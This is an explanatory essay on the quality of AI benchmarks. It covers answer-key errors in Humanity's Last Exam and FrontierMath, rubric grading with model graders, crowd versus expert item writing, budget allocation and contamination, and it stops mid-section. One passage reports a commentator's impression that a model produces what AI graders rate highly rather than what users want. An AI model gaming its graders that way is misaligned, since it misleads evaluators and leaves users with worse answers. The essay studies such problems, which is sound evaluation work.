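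Suppose a test of 1,000 easy questions has wrong answer keys for 30 of them, and a model makes five real mistakes on the other 970. It scores about 96.5%. A developer who knows the test contains errors may blame them for the whole shortfall and call the test solved. But at that rate of real mistakes, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would get roughly 5,000 wrong.

To show that a model is reliable, a test needs many questions as well as a clean answer key. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ sound questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 questions.

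Correcting a test is easier when the checker records where each error is. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, sorts errors by whether they occur in the question, the final answer or the written solution. A question may omit a condition the reader needs or rely on a theory that later research has overturned. An answer may be incorrect, incomplete or too vague to verify. A solution may contain bad reasoning, or apply a rule outside the field where it holds, even when the final answer is right.

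These faults need different repairs. Evaluators can add a missing condition to the question and correct a wrong answer in the key. If only the worked solution is faulty, they can still use the item to grade final answers, but someone should solve it again from scratch, since bad reasoning is a reason to distrust the answer. If later research has overturned an item's answer, it is probably best to retire the item.

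### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has attracted the most attention for its errors. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the test's biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

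*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower figure from the organisers, an expert disagreement rate of about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The two percentages measure different things, and neither is a clean estimate of $e$. An expert who disagrees with a key may be wrong, and a paper that contradicts a key may be outdated or describe a different experiment. "Misleading" also covers answers that hold only under assumptions the question left out. Neither figure covers the whole exam, which also has many questions in mathematics and other subjects.

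The difference still matters when reading a score. If $b$ is 5%, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 75% if 18% of the keys were wrong, and about 65% if 29% were.

The errors may have arisen because the organisers took questions from an open call, because reviewers had too little time, or because the organisers kept questions that leading models had failed.

FrontierMath is evidence that the open call alone doesn't explain the errors. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems and other experts vetted them, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure may include some minor faults, since the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in only about a third of the problems. Mathematics questions also go wrong in different ways from chemistry questions, but recruiting experts directly clearly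 doesn't guarantee correct answer keys.

Short review time is a more likely explanation. The Decoder reports that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. In that time, a reviewer can notice that a question is vague but can't rederive a reaction mechanism or search the literature for a contrary result. Review time is an even bigger problem for FrontierMath, because a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

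Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If models could answer 80% of the sound submissions, a fault rate of 7.6% before filtering would become 29% afterwards. If they could answer half, the initial fault rate would have to be 17% to reach the same 29%. Careful writers could plausibly have a fault rate of 7.6%, so the filter may explain much of the problem even if contributors to the open call were not unusually careless.

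Most likely, then, the filter concentrated the errors and a brief review let them through. To test this, organisers could have experts check a random sample of all submissions, including those that models solved, giving half of the experts an hour per question and the other half five minutes. If close to 29% of all submissions were faulty, the filter would not have concentrated the errors.

The makers of the exam have also tried to correct it. Scale AI, the data company that created it with the Center for AI Safety, ran a bug bounty inviting the public to report major errors. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The company uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations.

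Users of a refined set should ask how its makers decided which questions to keep. Keeping only the questions where strong models confirmed the answer key would remove most wrong answers, but it would also remove sound questions that no model could yet solve and favour the models used for checking. Having experts answer the questions without seeing the key avoids these problems but costs much more.

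HLE-Diamond takes open answers, so a language model checks whether each response is equivalent to the key. The task is narrow, for example recognising that 0.5 and one half are the same number, but the model can still make mistakes. A mistake can make a correct response lose a mark, just as a wrong key can.

### Grading with a rubric

When a question has no single correct answer, a rubric replaces the answer key, and it has more places for mistakes. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the leading example in medicine. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a response should not do. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points the response earns divided by the maximum possible.

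The question about warfarin and co-trimoxazole might have this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the risk of bleeding | +8 |
| Tells the family to ring the prescriber before the first dose | +7 |
| Uses words that a relative would understand | +3 |
| Advises the father to stop his warfarin on his own | −8 |

Suppose a response names the risk in plain words but advises the father to stop his warfarin. It earns 8 + 3 − 8 = 3 points out of 18, or 17%. If the grader overlooks the dangerous advice, that single error raises the score to 61%.

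Adding up points can hide a dangerous response even if the grader makes no mistakes. A response that met all four criteria would get 10 points out of 18, or 56%, although it could lead to a stroke. An evaluator can prevent this by making some criteria decisive. For example, FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in Artificial Analysis' index, gives no points to a response that fails any check marked as blocking. A pharmacist could mark the last criterion in the same way.

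To find out whether a model grades well, evaluators compare its verdicts with those of physicians. Plain agreement can mislead. If 90 of 100 criteria are met, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the physician 90% of the time. The usual measure for HealthBench is a balanced F1 score, which treats "met" and "not met" as equally important. For each verdict, it combines precision $P$, the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that the physician shares, with recall $R$, the share of the physician's verdicts of that kind that the grader reproduces:

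$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It then averages the two results. The grader that accepts everything gets 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its balanced score is only 0.47.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested its graders on 52 of the original English cases for which physicians' verdicts are public. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 when compared with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 when compared with each other. So the graders did nearly as well as another physician would have. But the sample was small, and OpenAI uses a different grader.

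A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each physician is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will then agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, but a perfect grader will agree with each of them in 85%. The Japanese cases showed a similar pattern. Two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, while the final verdicts, after adjudication of their disagreements, scored 0.858 against one and 0.898 against the other. A grader that only equals the agreement between physicians is therefore about as good as one physician.

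Many of those mistakes cancel out over a large test, but leniency doesn't. If a grader accepts 95% of the criteria that a response meets and also 20% of those it doesn't, a model that meets 50% of the criteria will score 57.5% and one that meets 90% will score 87.5%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 30. An evaluator can estimate the grader's two rates from a sample that physicians have marked, then correct the scores.

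*JHealthBench-L* also screened its candidate graders for reliability. It excluded any grader whose output was still unreadable after ten retries more than 1% of the time, whose output was cut off more than 1% of the time, or whose verdicts were the same across three gradings for less than 90% of the items. If a grader came from the same developer as a tested model, a second grader also had to rank that model. Such rules take little effort to apply and remove the worst graders, but a grader that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

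A grader's agreement with physicians can also decline as the models it grades change. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. But if it is right, a grader that agreed with physicians on last year's responses may be too generous to this year's, so evaluators should have physicians mark a fresh sample whenever they test an important new model.

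### Models as reviewers

Grading against a rubric is easier than deciding what is good in the first place. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. These judgments have no answer key, so the paper measured how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers did.

The task was hard for people too. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

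Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a clear preference, meaning that one researcher was strongly confident in it after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference on an estimated 77% of these, and on 83% of the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

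Of the 19 models compared, Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. Even the 60% could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would average about 60% on 92 pairs. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and showed a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time, which suggests that it has at least some skill.

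Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone who uses a model to compare two texts should run the comparison in both orders.

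Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so TASTE is a poor guide to which of these models judges best.

TASTE also found that discussion alone did not make human reviewers agree more. Across all levels of confidence, agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other went from 53% before the discussions to 49% after them. It reached 68% only for strongly confident judgements, up from 59% before the discussions. With 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, that rise could be chance. Most of the improvement came from discarding the judgements of people who were unsure, which is sensible but leaves a test made up of the easier cases.

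According to recordings of the discussions, about 37% of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question, or not knowing earlier work. A conversation can resolve these. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters, and a third opinion adds a vote without resolving those.

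A different risk is that a model approves everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), experts judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. Current models may do much better, but an evaluator should still test any reviewer, human or machine, by hiding some known errors among the items. If the reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors and finds 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones, so about 15 remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so errors that writers have actually made work better than crude invented ones.

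Models can still be useful for checking facts and calculations. A model's answers exposed mistakes in the physicists' solutions for TheoPhysEval, and AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that expert vetting had missed. A person can confirm a calculation error by working through the steps, but has no similar way to confirm a preference between two research proposals.

### Choosing who checks an item

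How much checking an item needs depends on whether the checker could recognise a mistake, and on what happens if nobody does:

| What needs checking | Who is enough |
|---|---|
| Wording, typing errors, or what a picture shows | Two or three members of the crowd |
| Arithmetic, computer code, or whether two formulas are equal | A program, or a model that runs one |
| A specialist fact or calculation with a definite answer | A model to flag possible errors, and an expert to decide |
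| Advice that could injure someone | A second expert who answers blind, and a likely user who reads for missing details |
| Quality, importance or taste | Several experts, with their disagreements on record |

Crowd members can usefully report errors in any of these categories, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, but they should not have the final say on specialist items.

Evaluators should check an answer key with models first, because models cost less than experts. Suppose pharmacists have written 500 questions with definite answers. The evaluator runs three strong models from different developers on all of them, and on 100 questions at least one model's answer differs from the key. An expert who did not write the questions answers these 100 without seeing the key or the models' answers. If the expert's answer matches the key, the key stays as it is. If not, the writer and the expert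 compare their reasoning, and the evaluator corrects the key, rewrites the question or drops it.

The other 400 items may also have wrong keys, since the models and the writer may share a mistake. The same expert answers a random 100 of them, which brings the expert's total to 200 questions instead of 500. If two of these 100 have wrong keys, the best estimate is that about eight of the 400 do, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 28.

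Two wrong keys in a hundred hardly matter when an evaluator is comparing models that score 50% and 70%, but they are far too many when the evaluator wants to know whether a model's error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. In that case, the expert should also answer the remaining 300 questions.

When advice could injure someone, the saving is not worth the risk, so a second expert should answer every item. If the two experts still disagree about a fact after comparing their reasons, the evaluator can ask a third. But if one pharmacist would tell the daughter to ring the prescriber and the other would send her to the pharmacy counter, both answers may be good, and the rubric should accept either.

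## Combining experts and the public within one budget

An evaluator who has experts check the crowd's items is already paying both groups, and has to decide how to divide the work and the money between them. There are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | The public | The experts |
|---|---|---|
| Submit and review | sends in finished items | accept, revise or reject them |
| Define and fill | writes items for assigned categories | choose the categories and the rules |
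| Report and explain | reports failures it has noticed | reproduce each failure and look for its cause |
| Side by side | writes one set of items | write another set, which the evaluator scores separately |

### Submit and review

In effect, Humanity's Last Exam used an open call to find experts its organisers didn't know. Phan and colleagues report that the nearly 1,000 contributors came from more than 500 institutions and were mostly professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

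Contributors supplied the question, the answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question across the 2,500 in the public exam, although most accepted questions earned no money. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, lists a consortium of contributors as an author alongside the two organisations that ran the project.

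Before contributors could submit a question, several leading models had to attempt it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and two more models tried those without pictures. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model that tried it got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, because models can guess. If four models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right 59% of the time.

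The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. One question may account for several attempts, because if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to revise the question, for example by adding more options.

Two rounds of human review followed. In the first, people with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent advice to the contributor, who could revise it. Each question received one to three reviews. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough of the earlier reviewers read the questions again, along with the first reviewers' comments, and scored them from 0 to 6. The organisers made the final decision. The public exam contains about 19% of the questions that had passed the model filter, and the organisers kept a further set private.

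Reviewers use both scales mainly to rate how difficult, original and clear a question is. They can give any score on either scale without solving the question, which helps to explain the wrong answers that auditors found later.

The organisers estimated that a first-round review would take three to five minutes. At that rate, one to three reviews of each of 13,000 questions would take 650 to 3,250 hours. An hour on each of the 2,500 questions in the public exam would take 2,500 hours, which is within that range. An organiser with a similar amount of expert time could give each question one quick review, just to discard unsuitable ones, and spend most of the hours solving the questions that remain.

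### Unsolved questions from community websites

People also write hard questions without intending to test a model. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. These questions are more realistic than most exam questions because somebody wanted to know the answer to each one.

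The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Using simple rules, they kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes for their site. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and another model, o4-mini, screened the questions. To pass, a question had to be judged clear, solvable in principle and objective. o4-mini also had to estimate at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve the question. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. For many sites, they took the unanswered questions with the most votes.

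Using popularity in place of expert judgement saves money, but it affects coverage. Of the 500 questions, 395 are about science (including mathematics) and only 16 are about culture and recreation. Some questions may also be unsolved because no suitable expert has tried them.

Since there is no answer key, someone has to check the models' answers. Nie, Liu and colleagues use automatic checks to decide which answers people should read. A model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and the answer must pass every time.

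The researchers tested such checks on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the answer keys hidden. The most precise version passed an answer only if two models both approved it. The reported percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were correct, and that this version passed 40 answers, 16 of them correct. A person who read only those 40 would find a correct answer 40% of the time instead of 13%, but would miss the other 49 correct answers.

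This version's overall accuracy was 85.4%, below the 87% that a checker would have scored by rejecting every answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a checker when most answers are wrong.

At least one model's answer passed the automatic checks for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People with relevant expertise, including some of the original askers, had checked answers to 91 of these and found a correct one for only 10. Nie, Liu and colleagues point out that the answers people managed to check are more likely to be wrong than the rest, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. One common fault that the automatic checks missed was citing works that don't exist.

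The project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, ranks models by how many of their answers people have verified. GPT-5 has the most answers that passed the automatic checks (88), but it ranks below o3 Pro because people haven't verified any of them, perhaps only because nobody has read them. The nine models listed date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can solve.

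Tests that use unsolved questions require someone to check the answers from every new model. They suit a community that wants the answers for their own sake, but are a poor choice for a company that needs a score quickly.

Experts can also judge how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the group relied on mathematicians, especially an editorial board, to sort its collection of unsolved mathematics problems by significance. Website votes are a weaker guide to significance because an easily understood puzzle can attract more votes than an important problem in a small field.

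### Define and fill

Experts who review finished items spend much of their time on items they reject. They can avoid some of this by giving the crowd better instructions. For example, pharmacists could list the dangerous mistakes they want to test for and have patients' relatives write the questions, much as the *STAR* study gave its red teamers generated instructions. The instructions should describe the situation without revealing the danger, or the writers will probably mention it in their questions.

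In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this arrangement over five weekly rounds. Crowdworkers read a short text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The researchers divided the workers into three groups of similar ability. The first group had only the basic instructions. The second also got new rules from linguists after each week's work, and the third got the rules and could discuss the task with the linguists in a chatroom.

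Between rounds, the linguists looked for patterns that might let a model guess the label without understanding the text. Each round, they banned five to seven words that had become too closely associated with a label. They also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a sentence that shared no important words with the text or depended on background knowledge.

The rules made the sentences harder for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers gave the model an existing set of training data and then tested it on each group's sentences:

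| Group | Model's accuracy, round 1 | Model's accuracy, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 84% | 87% |
| Rules from linguists | 82% | 82% |
| Rules and a chatroom | 86% | 84% |

The groups already differed by a few points in the first round, before the linguists had introduced any rules, so the final gap of five points between the first two groups overstates the effect of the rules. Relative to the group with basic instructions, accuracy fell by about three points for the group with rules and five for the group that also had the chatroom.

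The rules also made it harder for a model to guess the label from the sentence alone. The linguists fixed the weaknesses they were looking for, but models trained on the new sentences did no better on two outside tests, so there is no evidence of a wider benefit. Checkers agreed slightly less about the sentences that workers wrote under the rules (a kappa of about 0.64 instead of 0.71), so an evaluator who makes the instructions harder should expect to discard more items.

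The chatroom had no measurable effect on the sentences overall, but it nearly doubled the linguists' workload, adding 8 to 10 hours a week to the 10 to 12 they spent writing and updating the rules. With their time at $40 an hour, a sentence cost about 38 cents with basic instructions, 50 cents with the rules, and 60 cents with both the rules and the chatroom.

Workers attempted the optional challenges in fewer than 30% of their sentences, and tended to choose the more concrete ones. Parrish and colleagues suggest a bonus of at least 15% of the normal price. It would be better to make categories that matter for safety compulsory, because otherwise the hardest cells of the coverage grid will stay empty.

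### Training and assessing crowd writers

Experts can also spend their time helping crowdworkers write questions instead of working on the questions themselves. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. Some workers received only the basic instructions, while others also had to explain why each question was difficult.

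The remaining two groups took a tutorial with quizzes and practice questions, then completed three small rounds of writing. After each round, the workers received feedback, and the best 80% continued. In one group, experts in language research graded the work throughout. In the other, the experts graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the later rounds. About 20% of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

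Each method produced about 1,500 questions. To avoid counting ambiguous questions as hard ones, the researchers compared people with models on questions whose answer all the checkers agreed on:

| Method | People's lead over RoBERTa (points) | People's lead over UnifiedQA (points) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
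| Feedback mostly from the crowd | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled people's lead over both models. The result for UnifiedQA is less certain because it depends on only about 20 wrong answers out of 271 with expert feedback and 13 out of 340 with the basic instructions. It also applies only to the clearest questions. In the full samples that ten people had checked, people's lead over UnifiedQA was about the same for both methods.

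Written explanations did not help. About 48% of a sample were copies or near-copies of other explanations, and nearly all of these were trivial. The researchers did not reward workers for good explanations, so the result may show only that people put little effort into an unpaid extra task.

The crowd's feedback cost more than the experts' and produced weaker results. One reason may be that the crowd's graders agreed much less with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts). In the group with both kinds of graders, the questions' difficulty rose most after the only round that experts graded. Including the experts' own time raises the cost of their method to $4.23 per question, still less than $5.00.

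The cost per question would fall in a larger project, because training is mostly a fixed expense. Once trained, the workers wrote questions for $1.75 each, the same as workers who had only the basic instructions. Training added $2.48 per question, or about $3,900 over 1,580 questions. If the same writers produced 10,000 questions, it would add about 39 cents to each.

The method combined feedback with repeated selection, so it is unclear how much the workers learned. It may have worked mainly by finding people who were already good at writing questions. An evaluator could test this by selecting writers in the same way but giving feedback to a random half of them. If the feedback makes no difference, a paid trial without feedback would work as well and cost less.

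Nangia and colleagues also found that their questions were easier for models than those in two existing datasets, whose makers had asked for particular kinds of reasoning. The comparison is loose because the datasets used different passages, but it agrees with the linguists' results. Experts may get harder items by specifying what to write about, as well as by choosing the writers.

### Report and explain

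A tester can notice that a model has failed without knowing why. For Humanity's First Exam, the public supplied examples of failures, and researchers used them to decide which abilities to test. Kelly and colleagues then wrote 321 starting prompts, each meant to test a single ability, because a failure on a prompt that combines counting with reading could come from either. The finished exam contains 136 families of four related prompts, with each family built from one starting prompt.

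A starting prompt qualified if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. This standard is lenient, because a prompt that all five models answered correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of qualifying over the 20 tries. The standard suits a test of whether models succeed every time, but a developer deciding what to fix first needs to know how often each failure occurs.

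An expert who receives a report should therefore run the same prompt repeatedly. If the model fails in five of 20 runs, the best estimate of the failure rate is 25%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If it never fails, the report may still be genuine, because a failure that occurs 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

The next step is to change one thing at a time. Suppose the daughter reports that a chatbot approved her father's antibiotic after she said that the doctor had already checked. A pharmacist could remove that statement and run the question again. If the model then warns of the interaction, it can probably identify the risk but omits the warning when told that a doctor has checked. If it still approves the antibiotic, the pharmacist could name the risk directly to test whether the model can identify it at all. Developers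 would need to fix these two faults differently, and evaluators would need different follow-up items to test each fix.

Having experts check the public's reports takes little expert time unless people submit thousands of false ones. Grouping near-identical reports first would leave experts fewer to check. Some of the budget should still pay for experts to check conversations in which nobody reported a problem.

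### Two sets side by side

Keeping the two groups' test sets separate, rather than combining them as the other arrangements do, shows how much the conclusions depend on who wrote the items. If model A leads on the pharmacists' questions and model B leads on the relatives' questions, averaging the scores would hide that difference. B may understand vague questions better but know less about drugs.

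A difference in a single model's scores is harder to interpret. If a model gets 80% on the crowd's set and 50% on the experts', it may be weaker on the experts' topics, or the experts may have chosen harder cases on the same topics. The comparison is fairer if both groups use the same coverage grid and the same people check both sets without knowing who wrote each item. Any filter should also apply to both sets, since keeping only the items that a model failed would lower its score on that set.

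Publishing two scores also lets readers choose how much each should count. A hospital might care mostly about the experts' set, while a company that makes a chatbot for the public might give more weight to the crowd's.

### Dividing $36,000

Suppose that an evaluator has $36,000 to spend. An expert item costs $300, a crowd item costs $12, and the final score will combine the two sets. Survey statisticians have a rule for such cases:

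$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of items to buy from source $h$, $c_h$ is the price of one item, and $W_h$ is the source's weight in the final score. $S_h$ is the spread, or standard deviation, of the model's marks on those items. For items marked right or wrong, the spread is largest, 0.5, when the model gets half of them right.

The rule follows from the formula for the uncertainty of the combined score. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is

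$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

One more item from source $h$ reduces this variance by about $W_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h^2$, so one more dollar spent on that source reduces it by about $W_h^2 S_h^2 / (c_h n_h^2)$. If the reduction per dollar is larger for one source than for the other, moving money to that source lowers the variance. The reductions per dollar are therefore equal at the best split, and setting them equal gives the rule.

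With equal weights and spreads of 0.5, only the prices matter. Expert items cost 25 times as much as crowd items, and the square root of 25 is 5, so the evaluator should buy five crowd items for every expert item. The budget covers 100 expert items for $30,000 and 500 crowd items for $6,000. Other splits do somewhat worse:

| Split | Expert items | Crowd items | Standard error (percentage points) |
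|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 100 | 500 | 2.7 |
| A little more for experts | 110 | 250 | 2.9 |
| A little more for the crowd | 80 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| Equal numbers | 115 | 115 | 3.3 |
| Equal money | 60 | 1,500 | 3.3 |

The evaluator does not need to follow the rule exactly, because small deviations from it barely affect the result. Buying equal numbers of expert-written and crowd-sourced tests is as inefficient as spending equal amounts on each.

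The combined score is more precise than the score from either set alone. With the best split of the budget, the standard error is 5 points for the experts' set and 2.2 for the crowd's, so the difference between a model's two scores has a margin of error of about 11 points. That may be too imprecise for an evaluator who plans to publish the two scores side by side.

The weights deserve more thought than the prices. If the kind of question experts write makes up only a tenth of real use, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would split the budget into about 43 expert items and 1,930 crowd items. The combined standard error would fall to 1.3 points, but the standard error for the expert items alone would be 7.6 points. That would be too imprecise if the expert items were the ones about fatal mistakes. Weights should reflect how much harm a failure can do as well as how often the question comes up.

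A small spread also reduces the number of items needed. If a model gets 98% of the crowd's items right, the spread of its scores on them is 0.14. With equal weights, the rule then gives about 114 expert items and 159 crowd items. This is sensible for estimating an average score, but 159 easy items would contain only about three failures, which is too few to show what kinds of mistake the model makes.

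The rule also applies only to estimating a score. For finding new types of failure, the estimates of unseen types are a better guide to which group should continue testing.

### Allowing for wrong keys and overlapping items

The calculation so far assumes that every item is sound. Suppose 20% of the crowd's answer keys are wrong, and a model gets half of the sound items right but matches only 5% of the wrong keys. It will score 41% on the crowd's set instead of 50%, and its combined score will be 4.5 points too low. Buying more items of the same quality won't reduce this error. Combined with the standard error of 2.7 points, this error brings the typical total error to about 5.3 points.

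Suppose an expert can check a crowd item for $30 and always recognises a wrong key. Each crowd item then costs $42, and only 80% pass, so each sound item costs $52.50. The rule gives about 85 expert items and 200 sound crowd items. The standard error rises to 3.2 points because there are fewer items, but the error from wrong keys disappears. At these prices, checking every crowd item is worthwhile once more than about 7% of the keys are wrong. Below that, checking a random sample is better.

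The crowd's price advantage disappears quickly when experts reject many items. Nineteen percent of the filtered questions for Humanity's Last Exam reached the public version. At that acceptance rate, an evaluator who paid for every submission would spend $42 / 0.19, or about $220, per accepted item. Paying writers only for accepted items would lower this to about $170, most of which would go to experts for reading items they rejected.

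Crowd items can also waste money by overlapping. Suppose the crowd's 500 items are 100 ideas, each in five versions that a model either all passes or all fails. They provide no more information than 100 different items would, and the standard error rises from 2.7 to 3.5 points. Each distinct crowd item now costs $60, because the budget pays for all five versions. Applying the rule again gives 83 expert items and about 185 distinct crowd items, for a standard error of 3.3 points.

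In both examples, the rule shifts money towards the crowd as its items get worse. Spending on each source is proportional to $W_h S_h \sqrt{c_h}$, so if sound or distinct items become more expensive, the evaluator should buy fewer of them but spend more on them in total. This follows from giving the crowd's set half the weight, because a poor estimate of that half adds substantial error to the overall estimate. An evaluator who finds the result absurd should reconsider the weight.

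It is usually better to prevent overlap. If an expert spent $1,500 worth of time assigning topics, and this cut the average number of versions of each idea from five to two, each distinct crowd item would cost $24. The standard error would fall to 3.0 points, even with the smaller remaining budget.

If experts and the crowd write the same kinds of items, there is no need to buy a fixed share from each. The entire budget would buy 120 expert items, for a standard error of 4.6 points, or about 685 sound crowd items at $52.50 each, for a standard error of 1.9 points. The experts' higher price is worth paying only for items that the crowd can't write or whose mistakes a quick check would miss.

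### Model-written items

Language models can now write test items at almost no cost, and those items can look as good as human-written ones. In *Can AI Write MCQs?* (2026), nurse educators tried to tell ChatGPT's multiple-choice questions from those of another educator and were right 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. They also rated ChatGPT's questions slightly higher for realistic scenarios and the level of thinking required. But these questions had been refined and had passed quality screening, so the result is little evidence of how good unedited output would be.

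An earlier comparison, *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions* (2023), favoured the human writers, whose questions got the higher total score in 30 of 50 pairs. ChatGPT's scored higher in the other 20. The humans' average lead was 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so even then it could have been due to chance. The two studies used different subjects and methods, so they don't show how much models improved in between.

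Both studies measured people's opinions of the questions, but a question can look professional and still have a wrong answer key or be so easy that every model gets it right. A better study would mix model-written and human-written items, have experts answer all of them without seeing the keys, and compare how many keys turn out to be wrong and how well each group of items separates strong test takers from weak ones.

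Another problem with model-written tests is that a model that writes both the question and the key may put its own errors into the key, and related models may share those errors. Nie, Liu and colleagues found a similar bias in simple model checkers, which tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Their longer series of checks removed most of this bias. An evaluator should at least avoid using items written by a model to rank that model or its relatives, and should get the key from a person, a reliable document or a program.

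Having a model write the items also saves less than it appears to, because an expert still has to check them. If a model writes an item for $1, an expert checks it for $30 and half of the items survive, each sound item costs $62, compared with $52.50 for a checked crowd item in the earlier example. If 80% survive, the cost falls to about $39. Spending money to raise the survival rate, for example by giving the model good source material, will therefore save more than using a cheaper model.

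Models may be more useful for producing variations. For each $300 expert item, a model could write three other versions, with checks, for $93. Suppose that the model under test usually passes or fails all four versions together, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The number of independent items that four versions are worth is

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.8} \approx 1.18$$

The evaluator has paid $93 for the equivalent of 0.18 of a new expert item, which would have cost about $53. Buying new items is better for estimating an average score. But the variations also show whether the model gives the same advice when a relative phrases the question differently, which 100 unrelated questions can't show.

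## Keeping the test useful after release

A test begins to lose value once developers can see its items or scores. Its items may leak into training data (contamination), or models may score too high for the test to tell them apart (saturation). Developers may also tune a model to the test by training it on similar tasks or choosing the version that scores best. A rising score alone doesn't show which of these has happened, but comparing scores on different sets of items can help identify the cause.

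### How a test wears out

Suppose that a share $c$ of a public test's items has leaked. A model answers the leaked items with accuracy $m$ and the others with accuracy $a$. It will score $(1-c)a + cm$ on the public test but only $a$ on a private set of equal difficulty, so the gap is

$$c\,(m-a)$$

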